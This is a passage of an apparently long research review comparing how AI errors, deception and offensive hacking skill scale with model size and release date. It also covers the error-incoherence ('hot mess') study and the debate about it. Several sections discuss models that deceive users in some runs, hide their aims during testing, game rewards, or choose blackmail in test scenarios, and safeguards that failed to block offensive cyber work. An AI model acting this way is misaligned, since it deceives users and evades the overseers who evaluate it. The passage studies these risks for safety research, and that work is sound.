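AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The summary leaves out the bottom right cell of the table, where the lag is more than 7 months. At 4.7 months per doubling, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the closed models' horizons are 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

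The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2's weakness is sustained work. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it often completed the early stages of a long attack but never finished one.

Open models' lag behind the leading models can shrink in months while the difference in skill grows. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a model from February, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had come out in between. The lag behind those two can't be measured until an open model catches up with them, and the next leading open model, Kimi K3, did not catch up. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American evaluators found it better than GLM-5.2 at exploit development but well behind the leading US models, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive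 work.

Open models are also cheaper. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Repetition helps only with tasks that a model sometimes completes, so the low price matters more for short attacks than for taking over a whole network.

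### Release date and model size

All these trends track skill by release date. Newer models also differ in data, post-training and tools, so none of the trends isolates the effect of scale. Some of the gains didn't require a larger model. The two versions of Mythos Preview were checkpoints (saved stages) of the same model, yet only the later one finished Cooling Tower. GPT-5.3 Codex more than tripled its time horizon when it was given a larger token budget and another attempt at the tasks it had failed.

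Scale probably still contributes indirectly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working independently. If larger models are better programmers, they should be better hackers too. The persuasion studies included a group of models that differed in size but had identical post-training, but nobody has published an equivalent experiment for these long hacking tasks. The doubling time of 4.7 months describes how fast the industry's best systems improve, and without such an experiment it can't be converted into the effect of ten times the parameters or compute.

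## Random and systematic error

Most of the measurements so far count how often a model fails or succeeds, so they don't distinguish a model that makes the same mistake on every attempt from one that is right on some attempts and wrong on others. The distinction matters for the claim under test because a system that consistently works toward the wrong goal resembles an adversary, while one that fails unpredictably resembles a faulty machine.

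In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of models' error comes from inconsistency, and how that share changes with model size and task length. They concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI running a nuclear power plant starts reading French poetry instead, and the reactor melts down.

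### The hot mess theory

The idea goes back to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors. Many arguments about dangerous AI assume that a far more intelligent system would pursue a single goal far more consistently than any person or organisation. Sohl-Dickstein doubted this, because humans seem to be the most intelligent animals and still change their goals and sabotage their own plans.

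He tested the idea by surveying 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence and six by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis, and nobody ranked the list by both qualities. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

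This is weak evidence, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges, because it records the opinions of a small group of similar people. The six people who judged coherence also disagreed widely. Their instructions described coherence in several ways, including having a single fixed goal and not undermining oneself. A company with many unrelated products may fit the second description much better than the first. Observers may also call a clever animal incoherent only because they don't understand what it is doing.

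Even if the theory is right, a less coherent entity can be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that effectiveness is roughly total ability multiplied by the share of it that the entity applies coherently. For example, an entity with an ability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently would have an effectiveness of 8, while one with an ability of 100 that applies 30% of it coherently would have an effectiveness of 30.

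### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with a measurement. When a model answers the same question many times, its bias is the distance between its average answer and the correct one, and its variance is how much the individual answers scatter around that average. For several common measures of error,

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

An error-incoherence of 0 means the model's mistakes are the same every time. A value of 1 means its average answer is correct and all the error comes from variation around that average. Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and varied the random sampling used to generate text. On some tests they also varied the solved examples in the prompt.

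A question with two options shows how the measure works. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the ideal probability, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the other. Suppose the model puts all its probability on one option in each attempt and is right with probability *q*.

- A right answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one has an error of 1² + 1² = 2, so the average error is 2(1 − *q*).
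- The average answer gives *q* to the correct option and 1 − *q* to the wrong one, so the squared bias is (1 − *q*)² + (1 − *q*)² = 2(1 − *q*)².
- The variance is what remains, 2(1 − *q*) − 2(1 − *q*)² = 2*q*(1 − *q*).

Dividing the variance by the error leaves *q*.

| Chance of being right (*q*) | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 10% |
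| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |
| 99% | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.02 | 99% |

On a single question like this one, error-incoherence rises simply because the model gets better.

That is only an illustration. Hägele and colleagues total the variance and the error separately over many questions, then divide the first by the second, so error-incoherence can rise or fall as a model improves. For example, a model that is right in 60% of its attempts at every question has an error-incoherence of 60%, while a better model that is always right on nine questions out of ten and always wrong on the tenth has an error-incoherence of 0.

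More intuitively, if we pick one of a model's wrong answers at random and ask the same question again, the error-incoherence with two options is the chance that the new answer is right. With more options, a switch to a different wrong answer also counts, but half as much. The paper's main results use a different measure of error, based on the logarithms of the probabilities, but Hägele and colleagues found similar patterns with the Brier score.

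### Longer reasoning

The experiments were run in the summer of 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge. They also tried to fix problems in real software, where the error was the share of automatic checks their code failed. Other questions covered topics such as self-preservation and had a designated safe answer. Each model attempted each question or task at least 30 times.

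In one of the most variable cases, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on the questions that took more reasoning, or more actions in the software tasks. A model can make more mistakes without becoming more inconsistent, because it can repeat the same mistake every time. In the two-option example, making a question harder lowers the error-incoherence. The result therefore doesn't follow just from models making more mistakes on harder questions, although one reader called it obvious for that reason.

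Questions that need long reasoning differ from other questions in many ways, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. They split each model's attempts into those with more reasoning than its median for that question and those with less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation for this result. A short argument may be able to make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a longer one could make a case for any of them. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of the model. The comparison can't rule out this explanation.

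Another experiment gives a reason to doubt that long reasoning itself causes the inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets through the developers' settings, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If extra reasoning made errors less consistent, error-incoherence should have risen. More likely, a model that is unsure both reasons for longer and gives less stable answers. The same confounding affected the natural comparisons in the study of reasoning time ("Tasks on which larger models do worse").

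The correlation is still useful. When users see a model reason for much longer than usual, they have some grounds to ask again before relying on the answer.

### Model size

The results for size are less clear. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, grouping the questions by difficulty, which they measured by how long the largest model reasoned about each one. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

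The split arises because squared bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, while variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions. Some invented numbers show the effect. Here each tenfold increase in size divides the squared bias by four and the variance by two:

| Relative size | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 50% |
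| 10 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.050 | 0.063 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 89% |

The largest model in the table has the highest error-incoherence, but it is also the most consistent, with an eighth of the smallest model's variance.

Two other open model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, gave broadly similar results, although Llama 3 did not show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than parameter count did. At a given reasoning length, small and large models had nearly the same error-incoherence.

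The clearest rise with model size came from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function by moving downhill in steps of fixed length. Each network learned to predict the next step from the current position, written as digits. It then had to descend on its own from thousands of starting points, taking 2,048 steps from each.

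As the networks got larger, the bias of their final positions fell much faster than the variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The variance here differs slightly from that in the other experiments. Because the networks always chose the most probable digit, it must have come from the different starting points rather than from repeated attempts at one problem.

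### Averaging several answers

Inconsistent errors are easier to reduce than consistent ones, because averaging several attempts cancels out some of the variation. Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini answer each GPQA question 320 times and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32 answers. As the theory predicts, the variance was inversely proportional to the group size and the bias stayed the same.

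In the first row of the table above, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.200 to 0.050. The error would fall from 0.400 to 0.250 and the error-incoherence from 50% to 20%. Averaging any number of answers would leave the squared bias at 0.200.

Combining several attempts works better for answering questions than for taking actions. An agent can draft an email four times and compare the drafts, but it can't retry an irreversible action such as deleting a database. Hägele and colleagues point out that in such cases a model's inconsistent errors may be as hard to correct as its consistent ones.

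### The dispute over what the results mean

The paper drew strong criticism on LessWrong, mainly from the user RobertM. In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM accepts that errors become less consistent on longer tasks, but objects to the conclusions about model size and future AI.

One objection is that the evidence on size is mixed and leans toward larger models making more consistent errors. In most of the experiments, larger models' errors were about as consistent as smaller models' or more so. Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest group. RobertM thinks the increases for Qwen3 look like noise.

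RobertM also objects to measuring incoherence as variance's share of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of at least 99.9%, yet it would be extremely reliable and not a hot mess in the ordinary sense. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

The most important objection is that a model can be biased without having a wrong goal. The smallest networks in the bowl experiment ended up far from the lowest point because they weren't capable of following the path, and nothing suggests that they were aiming for a different point. Similarly, a model that always gets a chemistry question wrong because it has learned a false fact is biased, but its goal isn't wrong.

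Inconsistent errors can also be deliberate. Suppose that a model does what its user intends in 70% of runs and deceives the user in the other 30%. With two possible outcomes, its error-incoherence is 70%, so most of its error counts as inconsistency. Yet every deceptive run may involve careful planning. Many of the deception rates in "Deception in evaluations" fall between 0% and 100%, and a high error-incoherence would not show that those deceptions were accidental.

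RobertM adds that a model that hides its aims during testing would appear to make only harmless random mistakes. One of the paper's authors later replied under the post that such a model would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. That is correct if the test includes the situation in which the model acts on its hidden aim. Otherwise, the bias will not appear in the measurements.

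In an earlier reply, one author had conceded part of the criticism, agreeing that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for the safety of very advanced AI and that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. The author suggested the narrower term "cross-sample error-consistency" and promised revisions. The author also noted that the study did not measure a different property, whether the errors within a single attempt are related. That property matters more for the model that deceives in 30% of its runs.

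The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call its relationship with model intelligence inconsistent and describe the result for long tasks as the most robust.

The later reply still defended the paper's conclusions about size because two of its three main comparisons, the 2023 opinion survey and the artificial bowl task, showed a clear increase in error-incoherence with intelligence. But the third, which tested real language models on real questions, gave the mixed result. The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that making a model larger doesn't reliably make its remaining errors more consistent, but not the claim that larger models generally become more erratic.

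The comments contain a better argument for the paper's relevance. If a model were very good at achieving goals in general but had learned the wrong one, it should achieve that wrong goal nearly every time, so its failures should nearly all be in the same direction. One commenter gives the example of a game-playing agent that learned to move right instead of looking for a coin. Highly variable failures are therefore some evidence against this kind of misalignment. The commenter doesn't know how strong that evidence is, and the model in the 30% example shows one way it could be misleading.

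The two sides also disagree about how hard it is to build a system that consistently pursues one goal. Hägele and colleagues argue that language models don't do this by nature and that very few possible systems do. RobertM replies, using an argument written by Claude Opus 4.5, that very few possible systems write grammatical English either, and that training is a directed search rather than a random one. AI companies are also working hard on agents that can complete long tasks. The later reply accepts that training can produce such properties, but points out that the companies are trying to reduce total error, not to change how much of it is bias and how much is variance, so their efforts aren't evidence of which will remain.

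### Flawed training objectives

The paper contains its own warning about cases in which consistent errors would dominate. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts:

bias = deviation from the training objective + deviation of that objective from what the developers intended

They believe that the second part of the bias was negligible in their experiments, because the target was a correct answer, a working program or the bottom of a bowl. More capable models should get closer to their training objective, which reduces both the variance and the first part of the bias. Better learning does not reduce the second part, so that part may eventually make up most of the error.

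A flawed objective can reverse the trend in the invented table. If it adds a fixed 0.100 to the squared bias at every size, the total error still falls as the models grow, but the error-incoherence stays at 40% for the first two sizes and then drops to 31% and 20%, which means the remaining errors become more systematic.

Test scores that reward guessing and training that rewards only persuasion, both described earlier, are real examples of such objectives. A more capable model may pursue either one more reliably. Hägele and colleagues therefore think their results make it relatively more important to study reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended job, and badly chosen goals in general. Their prediction of accidents is about goals that nobody trained for, so it is not a reason to worry less about bad goals that training rewards.

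### Consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that more capable models state more consistent preferences, which at first sight points in the opposite direction. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models which outcome in a pair they would prefer, and repeated the questions with the order of the options swapped.

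They checked whether a model's choices fit a single ranking by giving every outcome a score with an average μ and a variance σ². The model's chance of preferring outcome *x* to outcome *y* is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the average scores are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the higher-scoring outcome 84% of the time. The better one set of scores predicts all of a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

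More capable models were more decisive, and fewer of their preferences were circular. Preferences are circular when a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce circular preferences in 25% of groups of three outcomes, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of groups were circular. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have developed value systems in a meaningful sense.

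The trend is better supported than that interpretation. The plots of decisiveness and circular preferences use MMLU scores as a stand-in for scale. Part of the trend may also reflect stronger models reading the questions better. A weak model that always picks option A, regardless of its content, would seem indifferent once the order is swapped, and its preferences would look random. The preferences are also answers to questions about imaginary outcomes, and an agent working on a real task may not act on them.

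The two studies measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Mazeika and colleagues compare a model's choices across many different questions and ask whether one ranking could explain them. Any ranking counts, however strange or harmful, so there are no right answers. Hägele and colleagues compare repeated attempts at the same question, measure them against a right answer and look only at the errors.

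The same behaviour can therefore score high on both measures. The table shows three hypothetical models that choose between two outcomes, one of which their developers intended them to prefer.

| Chooses the intended outcome | Stated preference | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | Strong, for the wrong outcome | 5% |
| 50% of the time | None | 50% |
| 95% of the time | Strong, for the intended outcome | 95% |

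If training turns the second model into the third, the only change is that the model picks the intended outcome more often, yet its preferences become more coherent and its errors less coherent.

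## How far the curves can be compared

The six trends are hard to compare because researchers measured different things, tested different models and plotted the results against different axes.

| Trend | Measure | Horizontal axis | Range of models | Capability or propensity | Direction | What weakens or reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Wrong answers and invented facts | Parameters, release date | 0.6 to 671 billion parameters; leading models of 2025–26 | Both | Knowledge rises; guessing follows no steady trend | Scoring that rewards guesses; facts that rarely appear in training text |
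| Unfamiliar inputs | Accuracy on new or altered inputs | Parameters, release date | 11 million to 175 billion parameters; agents of 2024–26 | Mostly capability | Accuracy rises, mostly in line with accuracy on familiar inputs | Inputs built to mislead |
| Inverse scaling | Accuracy on tasks that larger models fail | Parameters, training compute | About 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations, plus larger PaLM models | Both | Falls, then often recovers | Larger models; a solved example in the prompt |
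| Persuasion | Change in opinion, in points | Parameters, training compute | 70 million parameters to leading models | Capability | Rises with the logarithm of size | Differences in post-training |
| Deception | Rate of lying, scheming or cheating | Compute, parameters, benchmark scores | 0.5 billion parameters to leading models of 2026 | Mostly propensity | Mixed | Developers' training choices; recognising a test |
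| Offensive cyber skill | Length of hacking task completed | Release date | Leading models of 2019–26 | Capability | Doubles in about five or six months | Larger token budgets; no human defenders in the tests |

Cyber skill is the only trend not plotted against model size or training compute. Persuasion has the cleanest curve, because one group of models had identical post-training.

### One improvement, two curves

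An error curve and a capability curve can show the same progress. Suppose a model completes a task of length *t* with probability 1/(1 + *t*/*h*), where *h* is its 50% time horizon. This is the formula from "Offensive cyber skill" with *a* equal to ln 2 (about 0.69). The odds of failure are then *t*/*h*, so doubling the horizon halves them for tasks of every length.

| 50% time horizon | Failure on 15-minute tasks | Failure on 1-hour tasks | Failure on 8-hour tasks |
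|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20% | 50% | 89% |
| 2 hours | 11% | 33% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 67% |
| 8 hours | 3% | 11% | 50% |

Progress looks nearly finished on a graph of failures on 15-minute tasks, because only 3 percentage points remain. The same four models show eightfold growth when the graph plots the horizon, which has no upper limit. The next doubling of the horizon would add 8 hours to it and lower the failure rate by 1.5 points. Part of the contrast between fading errors and growing abilities can therefore come from the choice of vertical axis.

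The formula roughly fits real models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's method and found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons. The formula gives a ratio of exactly four. With a ratio of five, failures on 15-minute tasks would fall from about 23% to 5% instead of from 20% to 3%.

A similar conversion applies to tasks made of many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that gets each step right with probability *p* and can't correct a mistake. The longest task it completes with probability *s* then has about

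ln *s* / ln *p*

steps. For *s* = 50%, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. Less than one percentage point of accuracy makes the task ten times as long.

Success on a simulated network can jump suddenly because small gains in accuracy per step compound over a long attack. The attack in The Last Ones has 32 steps. A model with 90% accuracy per step would complete all of them 3% of the time. At 99% it would do so 72% of the time, and at 99.9% about 97%.

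Sinha and colleagues also tested the effect of size directly. They gave Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, named one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, so a single-turn test would have missed most of the benefit of size.

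The models' error rate was not constant, however. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns fell. This is more direct evidence that errors lead to more errors than Chakrabarti's study of long answers could provide, because the researchers controlled the earlier mistakes. Making the models larger did not remove the effect, but training them to reason before answering did.

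Whether the error rate or the horizon is the right measure depends on the purpose. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch, so there is a limit to how much she can benefit. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, so there is no limit to how much he can benefit.

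Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with a maximum, a model with a fixed training budget eventually catches up with one whose budget grows exponentially, if both keep benefiting from better hardware and methods. On a measure without a maximum, the gap may never close. For example, a chess program on a cheap phone can now beat a world champion nearly every time, but the strongest programs can still improve against one another.

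### What a time horizon leaves out

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same gain in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes people, whereas METR had assumed that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

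A model's chance of success on a single task near its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this figure would have been about 60% if the runs were independent. Many of these failures are therefore systematic, and trying again would not fix them.

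Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. A horizon of several hours for hacking therefore can't be assumed to hold for persuasion or any other skill.

### Shared obstacles

Post-training usually changes along with model size, except in the persuasion experiments that held it constant. Larger models are often newer, and developers have had more time to learn how to train them.

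The errors of highly reliable models are also hard to measure on both very long and very short tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because its suite contains too few longer tasks. It doesn't publish 99% horizons either, because these would require many more very short tasks and a single broken task could distort the result.

Mistakes in an answer key create another kind of ceiling. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions and a model's true error rate falls from 4% to 1%. The measured rate falls only from about 6% to 3%, so a fourfold improvement looks like a twofold one.

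Weak elicitation makes errors look more common and capabilities look weaker. If evaluators set up newer models better than older ones, both measured trends will be steeper than the real ones. METR tries to limit this problem by choosing tools for each model on a separate set of practice tasks and checking that each model had enough tokens. Many academic studies report such choices less carefully. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, proposes that researchers state which version of a model they tested and how they elicited its abilities. No setup is "best" for measuring propensities, because the rate of deception, for example, depends on the situation the evaluators choose.

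The choice of tasks can push error and capability trends in different directions. Kwa and colleagues point out that some benchmark designers remove the questions that the best current models answer correctly. Those models then score low, and later models may seem to improve faster than they would on ordinary questions. The inverse-scaling contest selected tasks because larger models did worse on them. METR's tasks all allow automatic scoring, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. The models METR tested did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones, so in this case the selection affected the level of performance more than the trend.

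### Safety scores and general capability

One way around the differences between axes is to compare many tests on the same models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did this to find out which safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. Their title is a term for presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety. The method has three steps:

1. Collect the models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks and put them on a common scale.
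2. Combine the scores into one capability score, giving each benchmark the weight that makes the combined score vary most between models. For 26 chat models, this score captured 70.8% of all the variation.
3. Score each safety benchmark so that higher means safer, and calculate the rank correlation between safety and capability.

The image test in the table used a separate group of vision models, with accuracy on ordinary images as the capability score.

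| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual, difficult images (ImageNet-A) | 0.98 | – |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Match between confidence and accuracy | 0.20 | – |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
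| Lack of hazardous cyber knowledge | −0.86 | −0.86 |

About half the benchmarks tracked capability closely. The top and bottom rows fit the claim that errors fade while dangerous abilities grow, but some rows between them don't. Agreeing with users, an unintended error, was more common in more capable models.

The bottom row is also weaker evidence than its number makes it appear. The cyber test consists of multiple-choice questions, and correct answers count against the model, so a more knowledgeable model scores as less safe almost by definition. Answering such questions is also very different from carrying out an attack.

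These correlations describe the models of 2024 and may not hold for later ones. In *TruthfulQA*'s first results, from 2021, larger models gave fewer true answers, but by 2024 more capable models scored higher on the benchmark. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post by the 2024 study's researchers about their work, predicts that the trend in agreement with users may reverse in a similar way.

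A reader of the post objected that more capable models tend to be newer and have had more safety training, so a correlation may reflect the history of AI development more than an effect of capability. If developers started removing hazardous knowledge from their best models, the cyber correlation could change sign. One of the researchers agreed that the results depend on the choice of models and recommended comparing models trained with similar methods.

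Another reader pointed out that a correlation doesn't measure the size of a change. The rank correlation is perfect whether four increasingly capable models have error rates of 10.4%, 10.3%, 10.2% and 10.1% or of 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

### Later tests of the method

Larger studies support the general finding but make individual correlations look less dependable. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) covers 53 models tested on 56 benchmarks, of which 48 were analysed after those with ceiling effects or formatting problems were removed. Some safety benchmarks again tracked capability. For example, accuracy on a popular test of social bias followed the rankings from reasoning tests more closely than those from other bias tests.

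Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models differently. The scoring method predicted agreement between benchmarks better than the concept the benchmarks were meant to measure, particularly when another model judged the answers. A result on one "deception" benchmark therefore may not hold on another. The main patterns held separately for models released before and after October 2024.

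Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* how much a correlation can depend on which models researchers include. They gave models fictional scenarios that offered a chance to blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, the correlation between knowledge-test scores and avoiding these acts was −0.44. Adding 19 models brought it to −0.16, although the change could be due to chance (95% interval for the change, −0.25 to 0.78). The correlation was 0.54 among the first six added models and 0.01 among the next 13.

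In an early sample of seven models, two other safety scores seemed to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Several of the deception trends are based on eight or nine models, so chance could easily have produced them too.

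After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues also found that the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in rankings for blackmail and leaking, and more than half for resistance to jailbreaks. The comparison doesn't show what caused the differences between developers, but capability alone can't explain them.

### Sound and unsound comparisons

The best comparisons measure an error and a strategic capability in the same models, at several sizes and with the same post-training. The persuasion conversations meet this standard, and the larger models in them were both more persuasive and more accurate. MASK also measured accuracy and lying in the same models, but their post-training differed, so its results are weaker evidence about the effect of size.

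Readers can also reasonably compare the directions of trends measured on different models, as long as each trend has support within model families. Larger models generally know more, do better on unfamiliar questions and write more persuasively, but the evidence isn't enough to conclude that they also generally deceive more.

The speeds of the trends can't be soundly compared, because there is no fixed way to convert between a point of opinion, a percentage of wrong answers and a doubling of task length. Converting everything to odds doesn't solve this, because the odds depend on how widely a test's questions vary in difficulty. In the time-horizon example, making the horizon eight times longer cut the odds of failure by a factor of eight under the simple formula, but only by a factor of about six when 80% horizons were a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

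Comparing the hacking curve with a curve of hallucination against model size is even worse, because the hacking curve uses release dates. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to test both hallucination and hacking on one family of models with identical post-training, using hacking tasks long enough that the largest model still fails some of them.

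## From the curves to the question of which risks dominate

Even if the curves were fully comparable, they would give only rates, and ranking the risks also requires knowing how much the models are used. Suppose a model makes an error in 1% of tasks and people give it 1 million tasks a day, so it makes 10,000 errors a day. If a better model cuts the rate to 0.25% but people trust it with 10 million tasks a day, it makes 25,000.

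### From a rate to expected harm

The expected harm from errors is roughly

tasks × error rate × share of errors nobody catches in time × average cost of an uncaught error

The formula for attacks looks similar:

attempts × success rate × share that defences fail to stop × average cost of a successful attack

The number of attempts depends on how many people want to cause harm and how often a model attacks on its own initiative, and a capability curve measures neither. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate how much the other factors matter.

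| | Tasks or attempts a day | Error or success rate | Share that gets through | Cost each | Expected harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, early model | 1 million | 1% | 20% | $50 | $100,000 |
| Errors, later model | 10 million | 0.25% | 20% | $50 | $250,000 |
| Attacks, early model | 100 | 2% | 50% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Attacks, later model | 100 | 20% | 50% | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Attacks, later model, better defences | 100 | 20% | 5% | $50,000 | $50,000 |

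Errors do more harm than attacks with the early model, but less with the later one. Better defences then make errors the greater harm again, although the model's skill hasn't changed.

Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the most expensive errors may be the hardest to catch. Suppose one error in a thousand costs $40,000 and the rest cost $10 each, for an average of about $50. If reviewers catch 80% of the cheap errors but none of the expensive ones, the harm is about four times what the formula gives.

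Researchers have curves for the rates but hardly any data for the other columns. The main international assessment, the International AI Safety Report 2026, does not try to rank the risks. The report, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, separates misuse from malfunctions and counts both unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions. On reliability, it concludes that current methods reduce failures but not to the level that many high-stakes uses need. On cyberattacks, it leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. It also reports that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

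### Skill that someone can aim

Shah and colleagues' plan for Google DeepMind comes closest to saying that strategic capabilities will dominate, since it leaves out mistakes and concentrates on misuse and misalignment. One argument for this priority is that attackers can choose their targets. Suppose one computer system in a thousand controls something vital. A random error would hit that system 0.1% of the time, while an attacker can target it deliberately, pick the worst moment and try again after a failure. The skill available to attackers is also growing quickly, as the length of hacking tasks that models complete doubles about every five or six months.

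The best objection is that skill does harm only if somebody uses it and the target fails to stop it. The persuasion experiments show how large the gap between skill and harm can be, because a persuasive model changes few votes if few people talk to it. Likewise, a model that can hack does harm only if an operator has a motive to use it or the model tends to attack unprompted. The evidence on how such tendencies change with capability is mixed.

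Shah and colleagues also limit their judgment to severe harm. Mistakes could cause most of the total damage in an ordinary year while attacks cause most of the disasters. People who agree on every estimate could therefore still rank the risks differently, depending on whether they care more about disasters or total damage.

### The same skill in defenders' hands

Defenders can use a model's hacking skill to find flaws before attackers do. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in October 2026, security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. Australian agencies took several government websites offline for urgent repairs. The country's cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, wants the government to use AI to find weaknesses before others do.

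Defenders have a large advantage because repairing a flaw removes it for every attacker at once. But an attacker needs only one flaw they missed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and its maintainers use AI to find and repair 80 of them. If an attacker then independently finds five of the original 100 at random, there is a 68% chance that at least one is still unrepaired.

The balance between attackers and defenders also depends on which skill improves. Finding flaws helps both sides, while building exploits mainly helps attackers. Epoch AI saw a clearer jump in building exploits than in finding flaws with Claude Mythos Preview. Taken alone, that favours attackers, although a working exploit also helps maintainers decide which flaw to repair first. Early access to a new model favours defenders, but only until attackers have a comparable one.

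Persuasion has no equivalent of a repair. Nobody can fix a weakness in one person's judgment and thereby protect everyone else.

### More use, more accidents

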